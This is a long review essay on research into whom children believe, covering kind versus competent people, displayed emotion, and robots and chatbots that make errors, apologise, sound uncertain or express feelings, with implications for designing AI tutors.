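Four-year-olds were about evenly divided over who was right, but 23 of the 24 eight-year-olds sided with the mean girl, who had praised the painting. Most of these eight-year-olds would still rather have been friends with the nice girl, so they hadn't forgotten which girl was mean. When asked why they chose that girl as right, 75% of all the children pointed to the praise, and only 17% mentioned that a girl was nice. When Croce and Boseovski gave 20 other children a nice girl who praised the painting and a mean girl who criticised it, every child sided with the nice one.

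The children had no evidence about the painting and the question had no correct answer, so they weren't being credulous. Still, children who discount criticism this consistently won't benefit much from a teacher who marks honestly. It's also unclear how far the result applies to a child's own work, where praise is more welcome but the child has seen the work being judged.

Children can also favour positive testimony over accuracy and expertise. In an earlier experiment by Boseovski (2012), children saw how characters behaved, then heard one informant correctly describe them as nice or mean and another describe them incorrectly. When the two informants then disagreed about a stranger, most three- to seven-year-olds accepted that the stranger was nice, whichever informant had said so. Marble and Boseovski also describe an experiment in which an expert disagreed with either one or three laypeople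 about somebody's art or music. Most four- to eight-year-olds agreed with whoever had praised it. But the six- to eight-year-olds were more likely than the younger children to want future lessons from the expert, so they could recognise a good teacher even when they rejected her judgement.

Children have a reason to take bad news about an unfamiliar animal seriously. Boseovski and Thurman (2014), in *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal*, told 60 children about an Australian marsupial, either a cuscus or a quoll. A zookeeper and a woman described as "just like your mom" disagreed about it. One said it was small and cuddly and loved playing with children, and the other said it was dirty and smelly and hunted other creatures. Three- to five-year-olds sided with the zookeeper more often than chance, and whether her news was good or bad made no reliable difference. Six- and seven-year-olds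 sided with her much more when her news was good. They rated how right each woman was from 0 to 2. When the zookeeper praised the animal, she scored 1.87 and the mother 0.47. When the mother praised it, the zookeeper scored 1.0 and the mother 1.33, a difference small enough to be chance.

The experimenters then invited the children to put a hand into a crate that supposedly contained the sleeping animal but actually held a stuffed toy. Thirty-five of the 60 reached in, and those who believed the positive description were somewhat more likely to. The younger children, who had said that the zookeeper was right, hesitated longer if the mother had given the warning than if the zookeeper had. What a child says about an informant can differ from how she acts on that informant's word, even within a few minutes.

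Children's judgment about whom to trust may not improve steadily with age. The experiments with mistaken speakers show that preschoolers get better at tracking accuracy, but during those years and afterward, children also become more inclined to believe good news.

### Smiles, frowns and mismatched words

Kindness is a trait that a person shows in how she treats others over time. Displayed affect is the emotion a speaker shows while talking. It can change from one sentence to the next, and it doesn't always match how kind the speaker is. The experiments by Landrum and colleagues don't separate kindness from displayed affect, since the men showed their niceness through their expressions and voices.

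People of all ages connect expressions with trustworthiness. *Judging trustworthiness from faces* (2016) cites computer-modelling work in which adults tended to classify a face as happy when researchers exaggerated its trustworthy features, and as angry when researchers exaggerated its untrustworthy ones. This connection can affect which names people accept for objects. In *Emotional expression and vocabulary learning in adults and children*, Clément, Bernard and colleagues (2013) had two avatars propose different names for an unknown object while looking happy, angry or neutral. In the first experiment, the expressions influenced which name adults chose.

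A speaker's tone may matter less when nobody disagrees with her and the child only has to learn a word. *Effect of emotional prosody and referent characteristics on novel noun learning* (2024) cites two earlier experiments in which an emotional tone of voice interfered with adults' learning of new nouns but had no effect on children's. The experiments used different methods for adults and children, so the difference may not be due to age. Remembering a word is also a different task from deciding which of two people to believe, so a tutor's cheerful voice could affect one without affecting the other.

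Gillis and Nilsen (2016), in *Consistency between verbal and non-verbal affective cues*, studied how children respond to displayed emotion when they know almost nothing else about the speaker. They showed short videos of 12 women, one at a time, to 20 children aged four and five and 22 aged seven and eight. Each woman announced good or bad news, such as "I found my favourite book today" or "I lost my favourite book today", with either a smile and a happy voice or a frown and a sad one. In half the videos, the manner matched the words. The children were piecing together a story and earned a stamp for each detail they got right. After each video, they chose whether to get the next detail from the woman they had just seen or from another they knew nothing about.

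| What the woman did | Ages 4–5 chose her | Ages 7–8 chose her |
|---|---|---|
| Good news, happy manner | About as often as chance | More often than chance |
| Bad news, sad manner | Less often than chance | About as often as chance |
| Good news, sad manner | Less often than chance | Less often than chance |
| Bad news, happy manner | Less often than chance | Less often than chance |

The younger children avoided any woman whose words or manner were negative. They did not prefer a woman who was happy throughout to someone they knew nothing about, which suggests that sadness puts preschoolers off more than happiness wins them over. Twenty children are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the happy woman, and the same children rated her more believable than the others. But this is one of the few experiments that compare a happy speaker with someone who isn't unpleasant, and it suggests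 a smaller advantage for a cheerful tutor than the 70% in Landrum's experiment does.

Seven- and eight-year-olds avoided the women whose manner didn't match their words. They rated a woman who was sad about sad news as more believable than one who smiled about it. Younger children were just as good at judging how the women felt, so the age groups differed in how they interpreted the mismatch rather than in how well they read faces.

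In a second experiment, 44 new children chose which of two hidden stickers to keep, the woman's favourite or another girl's, so there was no right answer. Seven- and eight-year-olds no longer avoided the mismatched women. They also liked these women no less than the consistently sad ones, though they were far more likely to say there was something "weird or tricky" about what the mismatched women had said. By this age, then, children can believe a person they find unappealing, or distrust one they don't especially dislike. The four- and five-year-olds showed only a tendency to call the mismatched speech odd. Gillis and Nilsen cite earlier research in which children tended not to notice such mismatches until about six or seven, although four-year-olds took longer to judge a speaker's emotion when her words and voice disagreed.

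Gillis and Nilsen point out that people's words and manner match less well when they are lying, so a mismatch is useful to notice. Nine-year-olds seem to know this. Rotenberg, Simourd and Moore (1989) found that children of this age judged people whose faces contradicted their words to be less truthful, and expected a liar's face to differ from what the liar said. Younger children can discount a smile if they have seen it accompany deception. Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) found that five-year-olds tended to mistrust hints from people who had looked pleased while misleading somebody else.

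### Is it reasonable to trust the kind?

Landrum and colleagues called the preference for nice informants "troubling", since a friendly appearance can be "a carefully crafted act of manipulation". The case for calling it a bias is strongest at age three. Mascaro and Sperber found that children could not tell that a known liar's statement was false until age four. Children began to recognise a lie from the speaker's intention to deceive at about the same age, and kept improving for two years. Yet three-year-olds already preferred the benevolent speaker, so they can hardly have been reasoning that mean people tell more lies.

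To explain how the bias might work, Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) propose that children have a fast process that supplies a default judgement and a slow, effortful one that steps in under particular circumstances. In related experiments, Hermes and colleagues (2018) found that young children could choose informants rationally but fell back on an overall impression when it clearly favoured one informant. When one man is nice and the other nasty, that impression strongly favours the nice one, so a child may never consider which of them knows about eagles.

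On the other side, Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue that the major problem with what other people tell us is their interests and honesty, not their competence. If that is right, children should look for signs of goodwill. Croce and Boseovski likewise suggest that children may choose a nice non-expert because a nice person probably wouldn't try to deceive them. They also report that, in Mascaro and Sperber's third study, older children were more mistrustful of a mean informant and more often explained that mean people are likely to lie. A preference for kind informants can serve a three-year-old well even if she doesn't understand why kindness goes with honesty.

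This defence is plausible when the kind speaker knows somewhat less than the mean expert, but not when she knows far less. Suppose that a speaker knows the answer with probability K and, if she knows it, says it truthfully with probability H. Ignoring lucky guesses, she gives the right answer with probability K × H. If a mean expert knows 90% of the answers and a kind, completely honest speaker knows 60%, a child should prefer the kind speaker if the child thinks the expert tells the truth less than two thirds of the time, since 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A child who has watched him sneer might think that. But if the kind speaker knows only 10% of the answers, the expert would have to tell the truth less than one time in nine for her to be the better choice, and few children can think that even a nasty man lies that often about the names of bird parts.

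The third experiment by Landrum and colleagues looks like this second case, because the children knew that one man had no relevant expertise. Still, the children who followed him when he was nice had some reason to. A well-meaning person who doesn't know the name of an object usually says so, or says nothing. The children couldn't know that he was following a script, so when he offered a name, that was some evidence that he knew it, despite what they had been told about his expertise.

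There may be reasons to believe a kind person besides her honesty. *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* points out that treating testimony purely as evidence leaves out the interpersonal reasons a speaker gives a listener to trust her. A pupil may take her teacher's word partly because the teacher gave it to her and they have a relationship to maintain. Such reasons help explain why children go along with someone they like, but they don't make that person's statements more likely to be true.

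Children can often reasonably rely on a human teacher's warmth. A teacher knows most of what she teaches to seven-year-olds, so how much trouble she takes over the child matters more than whether she knows about neon. Her kindness also shows in what she does over months, which is much harder to fake than a smile in a video. And the concern that makes her patient with a child who is stuck also makes her look things up, correct her own mistakes and say when she doesn't know. Warmth is a weaker guide with a substitute the child met that morning, and it fails with an adult who is kind in order to get something. It also doesn't help a child spot an honest mistake, because a kind teacher who wrongly believes the answer is iron will say so as warmly as if she were right.

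A kind teacher's friendly voice and her reluctance to mislead a child come from the same attitude towards the child, but a talking toy's designer can choose its voice and affectionate phrases without changing how often its answers are right. The toy can sound just as affectionate when it has no basis for its answer. An older child's ability to notice a mismatch between tone and content won't necessarily protect her. If a toy announces in a bright voice that her hamster is probably dying, an eight-year-old may well find it weird and trust the toy less. If the manufacturer then makes the voice sad, she loses that reason for doubt, although the toy's information about hamsters is no better.

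## Experiments with machines: errors and expressed certainty

When a toy calls a car a book, a four-year-old can notice the mistake however affectionate the manufacturer has made the toy sound, and she has the same evidence against it as she would have against a person. To find out whether children use such evidence, researchers have repeated the naming experiments with robots, most often with NAO, the small humanoid also used in the guessing game with Italian children.

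### Two robots, one of them wrong

The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment by Brink and Wellman (2020) that closely follows Koenig and Harris's, but with a purple robot and an orange one instead of two strangers. Even three-year-olds sided with the accurate robot.

In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues put two real NAO robots on a table in front of 17 children aged three to five at a Canadian daycare centre. One robot named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate correctly, and the other misnamed them. Each robot then called a different unfamiliar object a "ferber", and the experimenter asked the child for the ferber. The children handed over the accurate robot's object 71% of the time, close to the rate found in other experiments with human speakers.

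The robots' records made no reliable difference in two other tests. In one, each robot called a different object a "gilly", and the experimenter asked for a "cheena". A child who trusts the accurate robot should infer that its object is the gilly and hand over the other one, but the children did no better than chance. In the other test, the robots gave conflicting instructions about whether to put a basket of toys on a red or a white sheet of paper. The children were no more likely to follow the accurate robot, and in the second round 13 of the 17 chose the inaccurate robot's spot. The sample was tiny, and some children may have forgotten which robot was which because the two looked identical. Still, children who have learned which robot names things correctly may not use that knowledge when a robot tells them what to do.

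### A robot or a person

Both informants in these experiments were machines, so the results can't show whether children judge machines more harshly than people. Li and Yow (2024) made that comparison with 120 Singaporean children aged three to five in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more…*. Each child watched one informant, either a NAO robot or an adult, name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The informant then named new objects, and the child could accept or reject each name. According to Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*, the adult's movements matched the robot's, so a livelier manner can't explain the results.

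Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate adult. But while children older than about four years and seven months distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate adult alike, younger children trusted the inaccurate adult more than the inaccurate robot. In *Do children really have a trust bias?*, an earlier summary of the same data, Li and Yow concluded that preschoolers may not readily extend to robots their bias towards believing people.

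Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found a similar pattern among 180 Chinese preschoolers averaging about four years old. Each child heard from either a voice assistant, a robot or a person. Children trusted a machine only if it had been accurate, but generally trusted a person even after errors.

This seems to conflict with how three-year-olds responded in *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). Canadian children heard conflicting names from a NAO robot that had been accurate and a person who had been inaccurate. Five-year-olds learned significantly more names from the robot, but three-year-olds accepted names from both equally often. The results were the same with new groups of children when Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, replaced NAO. The five-year-olds correctly said that NAO had mechanical insides, so they hadn't mistaken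 it for a living thing.

The two results would be consistent if three-year-olds trusted an accurate robot, an accurate person and an inaccurate person about equally, and trusted only an inaccurate robot less. A three-year-old would then reject the names given by a robot that had been wrong, as in the single-informant experiments. She would have no reason to prefer an accurate robot to an inaccurate person, so she would split her choices evenly between them, as in the experiment by Baumann and colleagues. By about five, children also trust a person less for making errors, so they prefer the accurate robot.

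A simpler explanation is that three-year-olds can't keep track of two speakers' errors, which they also failed to do in Koenig and Harris's first experiment with people. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a conference report on robots that communicated without speech, gives some evidence against this. Three-year-olds responded to accuracy but were reluctant to side with an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. Five-year-olds did side with the accurate robots, although the robots showed few signs of having a mind. The younger children apparently noticed who was right but still trusted the person to some extent.

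Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024) showed 111 children aged three to six online videos of a robot and a human naming objects. Either both were reliable, or only one was. Dolan (2024) reports in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that children preferred to ask and believe whichever informant had been reliable. When both had been reliable, they leaned towards the robot. Younger children preferred the robot more strongly, while older ones leaned more towards the human, especially when the human was reliable. This age pattern is hard to reconcile with the Singaporean and Chinese experiments, in which it was the younger children who favoured people.

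The task probably explains part of this. In Li and Yow's experiment, each child met only one informant, so a child who would accept a name from either couldn't show a preference. When a child has to choose between two informants who have both been right, a slight liking for the robot can determine her choice. The children in Stower and colleagues' experiment did like the robot, and tended to pick it as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to. Robots were probably also a novelty, and the appeal may fade once a child has had one at home for a few months. But novelty doesn't explain why younger children leaned further towards the robot than older ones, and the experiments don't show why.

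Stower and colleagues also asked which informant did things on purpose. Children picked the human when the human had been unreliable, but didn't pick the robot when the robot had been unreliable. This might explain why young children forgive people's errors more readily than robots'. A woman who calls a ball a shoe may be joking, and many preschoolers in Corriveau and Harris's study excused their own teacher as "just pretending". A child who thinks a robot doesn't do things on purpose can't excuse its errors this way and may conclude that it doesn't know.

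In the Italian guessing game, Di Dio and colleagues found no substantial overall difference between children's trust in the adult and in the robot. Many of those children were older than the age at which a difference disappeared in Li and Yow's study.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns names of objects, which a child could learn from anyone. A master's dissertation at Oxford also tested science and mathematics, with 107 Chinese children aged four to six. A picture of a NAO robot with a synthetic voice and a video of a woman made conflicting statements, first about things that were easy to judge, such as whether ice melts when it gets hot or cold, and then about unfamiliar things, such as whether a red object would float or sink. Children generally preferred the informant who had been accurate, most clearly for names of objects. They were less consistent in physical science, where they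 tended to say they would ask the robot even when it had been wrong, but then accepted what the woman told them. The sample was too small to draw firm conclusions about differences between topics, since a simulation with 100 children gave only a 48% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size.

### Four right answers, then four wrong ones

In most of these experiments the informant is either always right or always wrong, so children never have to change their minds about it. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 American children aged four to seven play an online game with a partner that was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. The partner, shown on video, was either a NAO robot or a woman called Anne. In each round the child saw a new object and three possible names, heard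 the partner's suggestion and chose a name. A bell or buzzer and coloured arrows then showed who had been right.

After each wrong answer, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some added "I am so sorry", and others gloated, "ha ha I told you the wrong one". A separate group of 168 adults played the same game. The table shows how often players followed the partner's suggestion. The ranges cover the different partners and reactions, and guessing would give 33%.

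| Round | What the player knew about the partner | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 61–62% | 80–82% |
| 6 | Four right answers, one wrong | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| 7 | Four right, two wrong | 7–43% | 39–64% |
| 8 | Four right, three wrong | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Children trusted a robot as readily as a woman when they knew nothing about either. After four correct answers and one error, most still followed their partner. Tracy had never been right, and children abandoned her as soon as she named the wrong cup. Most children stopped following their partner after a second error in a row.

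Older children were less willing to follow the partner even while it was right. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds of following it by 0.74. For example, if a four-year-old follows an accurate partner 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a seven-year-old would follow it about 62% of the time (odds of 4 × 0.74³, or about 1.6 to 1). Older children's caution lowered both terms of the acceptance gap, A_right and A_wrong.

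Flanagan and colleagues compared age groups by subtracting the share of suggestions that players followed in rounds six to eight from the share they followed in rounds one to five. This differs from the acceptance gap only in counting the first wrong suggestion, which players could not have predicted, among the right ones. The average difference was 0.45 for six- and seven-year-olds and 0.33 for adults, so the children were better calibrated on this measure.

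These results don't show that children are generally better judges of machines. An experimenter announced the result of each round to the children, while the adults played alone on a website and may have paid less attention. The adults may also have reasoned that a partner with a good record would recover, which is often true outside experiments. Giving up after two errors works in this game because the partner never recovers, but it would be a poor way to treat a tutor that is right 95% of the time. Despite the paper's title, children's scepticism wasn't specific to robots, since overall they trusted NAO and Anne about equally.

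The machine had an advantage only when it apologized. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the odds of following the apologetic robot were about three times those of following the apologetic woman. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children hear a person's apology as mere politeness but a machine's as sincere, because they don't expect it. They also suggest that children may hear it as a promise not to repeat the mistake. If so, the robot broke that promise three times in a row. Its apology contained no information about the next object, and every suggestion the children accepted after it was wrong.

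Designers have a good reason to make a robot apologise, since a child who abandons a good tutor after one glitch misses many correct answers. But an apology helps her only if the tutor's next answers are likely to be better. The evidence for the effect is also fairly weak, because it comes from an exploratory analysis that compared an apologetic robot with an apologetic woman, not with a robot that didn't apologise.

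### How sure the robot sounds

An apology comes after the mistake. A tutor that sounds unsure could warn the child beforehand, when she still has to decide what to believe. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, studied this with 40 Swedish high-school students, whose average age was 17.7, and a talking robot head called Furhat. Students judged eight statements about electric circuits as true or false. For each one:

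1. The student chose an answer without help.
2. The robot gave its own answer and four arguments for it.
3. The student gave a final answer, and nobody told them whether it was right.

On four questions of medium difficulty, the robot gave the right answer and the researchers varied how certain it seemed. To seem certain, it said "I'm convinced", spoke 10% faster than normal, looked straight at the student and nodded. To seem uncertain, it said that it might be wrong, spoke 10% slower with pauses, tilted its head and pursed its lips. Students who had first disagreed with the robot switched to its answer in 94.4% of cases when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it seemed neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain. The difference between certain and uncertain was statistically significant.

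These percentages represent 17 of 18, 19 of 23 and 10 of 14 disagreements, so they would have shifted noticeably if a few students had changed their minds. The robot was right each time, so its uncertainty made students less likely to accept correct answers.

The robot argued for the wrong answer on two other questions, the easiest of the eight, and sounded neutral on both. The table shows how many correct answers students gave before and after hearing the robot.

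| Questions | Correct before hearing the robot | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six on which the robot was right | 146 of 240 (61%) | 229 of 240 (95%) |
| Two on which the robot was wrong | 45 of 80 (56%) | 11 of 80 (14%) |
| All eight | 191 of 320 (60%) | 240 of 320 (75%) |

On the two deceptive questions, students first had the right answer in 45 of 80 cases, but gave it up in 34 of those. In the other 35 cases, they started with a wrong answer and kept it after hearing the robot's faulty arguments. In total, they ended up with the robot's error in 69 cases. Thirty of the 40 students got both questions wrong, and only one got both right.

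The students' overall score rose from 60% to 75%, so on average the robot helped them. But the robot also scored 75%, so the students would have done just as well by copying its answers. When they disagreed with the robot, they switched to its answer in 83 of 94 cases where it was right and 34 of 45 where it was wrong. The acceptance gap was therefore about 0.13 (0.883 − 0.756), and the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between the two rates. The gap might have been even smaller if the robot's errors had been on hard questions, since on the two hardest, where it was right, students switched to its answer in 37 of 39 disagreements.

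"Neutral" may also be a misleading label for how the robot sounded when it was wrong. Twenty-three researchers and professors who had worked with Furhat rated clips of it from 1 (highly uncertain) to 5 (highly certain). They gave the neutral version 3.9 and the certain version 4.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the robot probably seemed fairly sure of itself to the students when it made errors.

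Afterwards, students estimated on average that the robot had been right 78% of the time, close to the true 75%, but they couldn't tell which answers to reject. Hindsight may have influenced the estimate, since the questionnaire implied that the robot had made mistakes.

Students who had used large language models (the systems behind chatbots) more than average were more likely to follow the robot when it was wrong. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that experience with AI makes people expect it to be reliable. But they compared students on many characteristics, so some differences like this would turn up by chance.

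### When a warning would help

Since the robot never sounded uncertain while it was wrong, the experiment can't tell us how much a warning protects students from errors. We can get a rough idea by assuming that manner affects them equally whether the robot is right or wrong. Let c be the share of answers that students accept from a certain robot and u the share they accept from an uncertain one. Suppose the robot sounds uncertain on a share h_right of its correct answers and a share h_wrong of its wrong ones. Then:

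- A_right = c − (c − u) × h_right
- A_wrong = c − (c − u) × h_wrong
- Acceptance gap = (c − u) × (h_wrong − h_right)

With the figures from the circuit experiment, c − u is 0.944 − 0.714, or 0.23. A robot that sounds equally sure of every answer produces a gap of zero, even if it hedges them all, because students can't tell from its hedging which answers are wrong. A robot that hedges half of its errors and a tenth of its correct answers produces a gap of 0.23 × 0.4, or about 0.09. A robot that hedged every error and nothing else would produce a gap of only 0.23, since students would still accept 71% of its errors.

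The assumption may be too pessimistic. A student who already doubts a wrong answer may need only a slight hesitation from the robot to reject it. Raters had also found the uncertain robot only slightly uncertain, so a plainer warning could have a larger effect. A tutor can also say that it doesn't know and offer no answer, so that the student has no wrong answer to accept. In Koenig and Harris's work with people, even three-year-olds could use an admission of ignorance to decide whom to trust.

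A 2026 experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, cited in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, provides direct evidence that warnings can help when teaching chatbots make mistakes. Learners often engaged superficially and missed the errors, partly because they trusted the chatbots too much and partly because they had too much to take in. They adopted wrong answers less often when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. The citing paper doesn't give the learners' ages, so the evidence that warnings work for seven-year-olds is weaker than the evidence that they can work for some learners. In Fobert's experiments with people, three- to five-year-olds didn't reliably link a hesitant manner with lack of knowledge.

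### Errors a child can see and errors she can't

The teenagers in Sweden did much worse at rejecting a robot's errors than the six-year-olds who played with NAO, because their task was harder and not because they were more gullible by nature. The six-year-olds heard a buzzer after every mistake, and the preschoolers in the naming experiments already knew what a ball was. The teenagers had to find the mistake in an argument, and nobody told them whether they had succeeded.

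One of the robot's wrong arguments concerned a circuit in which current passes through a blue bulb and then divides between a red and a yellow one. The robot correctly said that the red and yellow bulbs together have less resistance than either alone. It then claimed that more current would therefore flow through them than through the blue bulb, making the blue bulb dimmer. But all the current that reaches the red and yellow bulbs has already passed through the blue one. If the bulbs are identical, the red and yellow bulbs each get half the blue bulb's current and a quarter of its power, so the blue bulb is the brightest.

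The flawed argument mentioned equivalent resistance, voltage division and Ohm's law, and most of its steps sounded like a physics lesson. Students had covered the theory in class and many had chosen the right answer on their own, but hearing the argument usually changed their minds. Students can catch the error if they remember that current isn't used up on its way round a circuit, but those who remember only the vocabulary will find the argument more convincing because it uses familiar terms. When a robot calls a ball a chair, a child has a reason to doubt its next answer, but an error like this one can make the robot seem more competent.

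Modern chatbots easily make this second kind of error because they can write fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. The platform on which 115 learners built their own chatbots had a slider for how confident a chatbot sounded and a separate bar for how confident the underlying model was in its reply. The slider could turn "I'm not sure, but" into "The answer is" without making the answer any more likely to be correct. Learners aged 10 to 13 set it significantly higher than those aged 14 to 18. A company that tuned a tutor's manner to younger children's preferences could therefore remove the hesitation that might have warned them of a wrong answer.

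## Experiments with machines that show or are said to have feelings

Researchers have tested whether a machine's apparent feelings influence children the way a person's kindness does. Some told children that a robot has feelings, and others used robots or chatbots that display feelings.

### A robot with a heart and a robot with a mind

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, told children about robots' feelings in three studies with 287 American children aged six to nine. The children saw pictures of NAO robots that differed only in colour, and an experimenter described each one:

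- The "mind" robot could figure things out, remember, make choices and talk to others.
- The "heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean.
- The "body" robot could feel pain and get hungry, tired or sick.
- The control robot could do none of the things that a child can do.

In the second study, the experimenter also told 96 children what each robot could not do, and checked that they had understood. The children then rated the robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). The table shows their average ratings.

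| Robot | How nice | How smart | Wish to learn from it | Wish to be friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Heart | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Body | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| Control | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

Children thought the heart robot was the nicest, but they would rather learn from the mind robot. They began to draw these distinctions at about age seven. Feelings still made a robot seem somewhat smarter, and children rated even the robot that could get hungry as smarter than the control robot. This effect faded with age, and by age nine and a half, children no longer thought the heart robot was smarter than the control.

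The third study tested whom children would believe. Two robots at a time gave different names to an unfamiliar object, and 48 children chose between the names. Children aged seven and a half or older chose the mind robot's names over the heart robot's more often than chance, an estimated 63% of the time or more. Each additional year of age multiplied the odds of choosing the mind robot by about 1.5. These figures imply that six-year-olds chose it about half the time and nine-and-a-half-year-olds nearly 80% of the time. Being nicer didn't help the heart robot even against the body robot, with children choosing the heart robot only 52% of the time overall.

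Another 48 children decided which robot to copy when giving stickers, toys or cookies to children who had none. They had no preference between the mind and heart robots at any age. They didn't know how much either robot had given, so they may have had little reason to prefer one.

The result for object names is reassuring compared with preschoolers' preference for the nicer of two twin men. But the children tested with robots were older, and neither robot was nasty. The experimenter also made competence very easy to judge by stressing the words "mind" and "heart" in the descriptions and repeating them whenever a child had to choose. Trait words also helped children choose competence over niceness in people.

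The lack of a preference before age seven and a half is harder to interpret. Younger children may not have seen why a mind matters for naming things. They may also have lost track of which robot was which, as the third study had no comprehension checks to rule this out. Its shorter descriptions also left open whether the heart robot could think. When Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi used these descriptions in their first study, children wanted to learn from the heart robot almost as much as from the mind robot (2.07 and 2.25). The third study may therefore underestimate how strongly children prefer a thinking robot to one that can only feel.

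A talking tutor seems able to both think and feel. No child in these studies met a robot with both abilities, so we don't know whether adding feelings to a robot that can think makes children believe it more. The children also only heard about the feelings from an experimenter, which is very different from hearing a robot say "I missed you" in a wobbly voice. Neither robot had ever been right or wrong, so the children's choices show which one they preferred to believe, but not whether they would accept an error.

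### A chatbot that says it cares

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied a chatbot that expressed feelings of its own. They had 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two conversations of about 175 words each. In both, a student whose project group had ignored their ideas talked to a chatbot, which encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group. The "relational" chatbot said things like "I care" and "I've got your back no matter what happens". The "transparent" one said that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talked about what many students go through.

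On scales from 1 to 5, the adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 versus 2.83), human-likeness (4.03 versus 3.30), likability (4.38 versus 3.77) and trust (3.95 versus 3.64). Trust had the smallest gap and was measured with a single item that ran from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust". Trust is also not among the effects the paper lists as holding up after the researchers accounted for adolescents' use of AI and their mental health diagnoses.

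Adolescents in Kim and colleagues' study probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful than the transparent one (4.29 versus 3.88), although the researchers conclude that the two were similarly helpful because the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. With about 280 adolescents rating both chatbots and ratings as spread out as these, a simple comparison of the two averages would find a significant difference. The researchers' test also adjusted for adolescents' demographic characteristics, which may be why it gave a different result. Replacing the relational chatbot with the transparent one might therefore leave adolescents with a chatbot they find less helpful.

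It's also unclear which part of the relational style made the difference. The transparent chatbot denied having feelings, avoided the first person and cited research, and any of these could have made it less appealing. The students' lines differed too. The one talking to the relational chatbot had an "awful" day and thanked it for listening, while the other had a day that "wasn't good" and never said thanks.

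Of the 253 adolescents who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational one and 14% the transparent one. Another 27 adolescents didn't want to chat with either. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational chatbot for their children and 29% the transparent one.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. They also had weaker peer relationships than those who liked both chatbots equally. Their average scores don't suggest severe difficulties. On scales with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, they scored 46.6 for family relationships, 55.8 for stress and 51.3 for anxiety. Much of the difference in anxiety arose because the 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were less anxious than average,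 scoring 44.9. The link between preferring the relational chatbot and stress weakened when the researchers accounted for AI use and diagnoses.

These correlations can't show whether stress makes a warm chatbot more attractive. If it does, the adolescents most drawn to an affectionate tutor may be those with the fewest people to check its answers with. But the study didn't measure whether anyone believed a false statement. An adolescent who says "I can trust" a chatbot may mean that it would be kind or keep a secret, not that it would get chemistry right. The relational chatbot made some questionable claims, such as that it cared and that it would always be there to listen, although the company could close the service. Nobody asked the adolescents whether they believed them.

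### Attention, questions and confidences

A machine can seem to care without mentioning feelings, just by paying attention. In *Young children treat robots as informants*, Breazeal, Harris and colleagues introduced 17 children, aged three to five, to two furry robots, one green and one yellow. Both robots looked at the child while speaking. When somebody else spoke, one robot turned to look at that person and the other looked in random directions. The second robot moved about as often as the first, but at the wrong moments.

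Each robot told the child about its favourite animal. The experimenter then showed the child an unfamiliar animal and asked which robot to ask about it. Fourteen of the 17 children chose the responsive robot. The robots then gave the animal different names. Eleven children accepted the responsive robot's name, three accepted the other robot's and three accepted neither. The preference for asking the responsive robot was statistically significant, but the preference for its name fell just short of significance.

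Children have good reason to ask someone who seems to be listening. It is less obvious why they should believe the attentive robot's answer, since turning towards a speaker doesn't show any knowledge of animals. Perhaps children took inattention as a sign of a poor informant, which is often reasonable with people. The experiment was also very small, and each child chose between names only once.

The children didn't simply believe the robot they liked more. They gave the two robots almost the same number of stickers, and 12 children wanted to play with the responsive robot again "a lot", while 14 wanted to play with the other one that much. They also remembered similar amounts of what each robot had said. A robot's attentiveness may therefore influence which robot a child believes without affecting which one she says she likes.

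A robot can also seem interested in children by asking them about themselves. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this with 293 children aged seven to ten at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child read eight questions to a NAO robot, such as how old it was. With half the children, the robot asked four of the questions back and commented briefly on the answers, for example "So you're quite grown-up already!" These children trusted the robot slightly more and thought it better at understanding their thoughts. The difference in how well they thought it understood them statistically accounted for the difference in trust.

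Children who believed the robot understood them were mistaken, because an experimenter with a laptop was triggering scripted replies. A tutor that asks about a child's hamster could gain trust in the same way. But the questionnaire measured trust as a belief that the robot was honest and well-meaning, so a child could agree with all of that and still doubt the robot's arithmetic.

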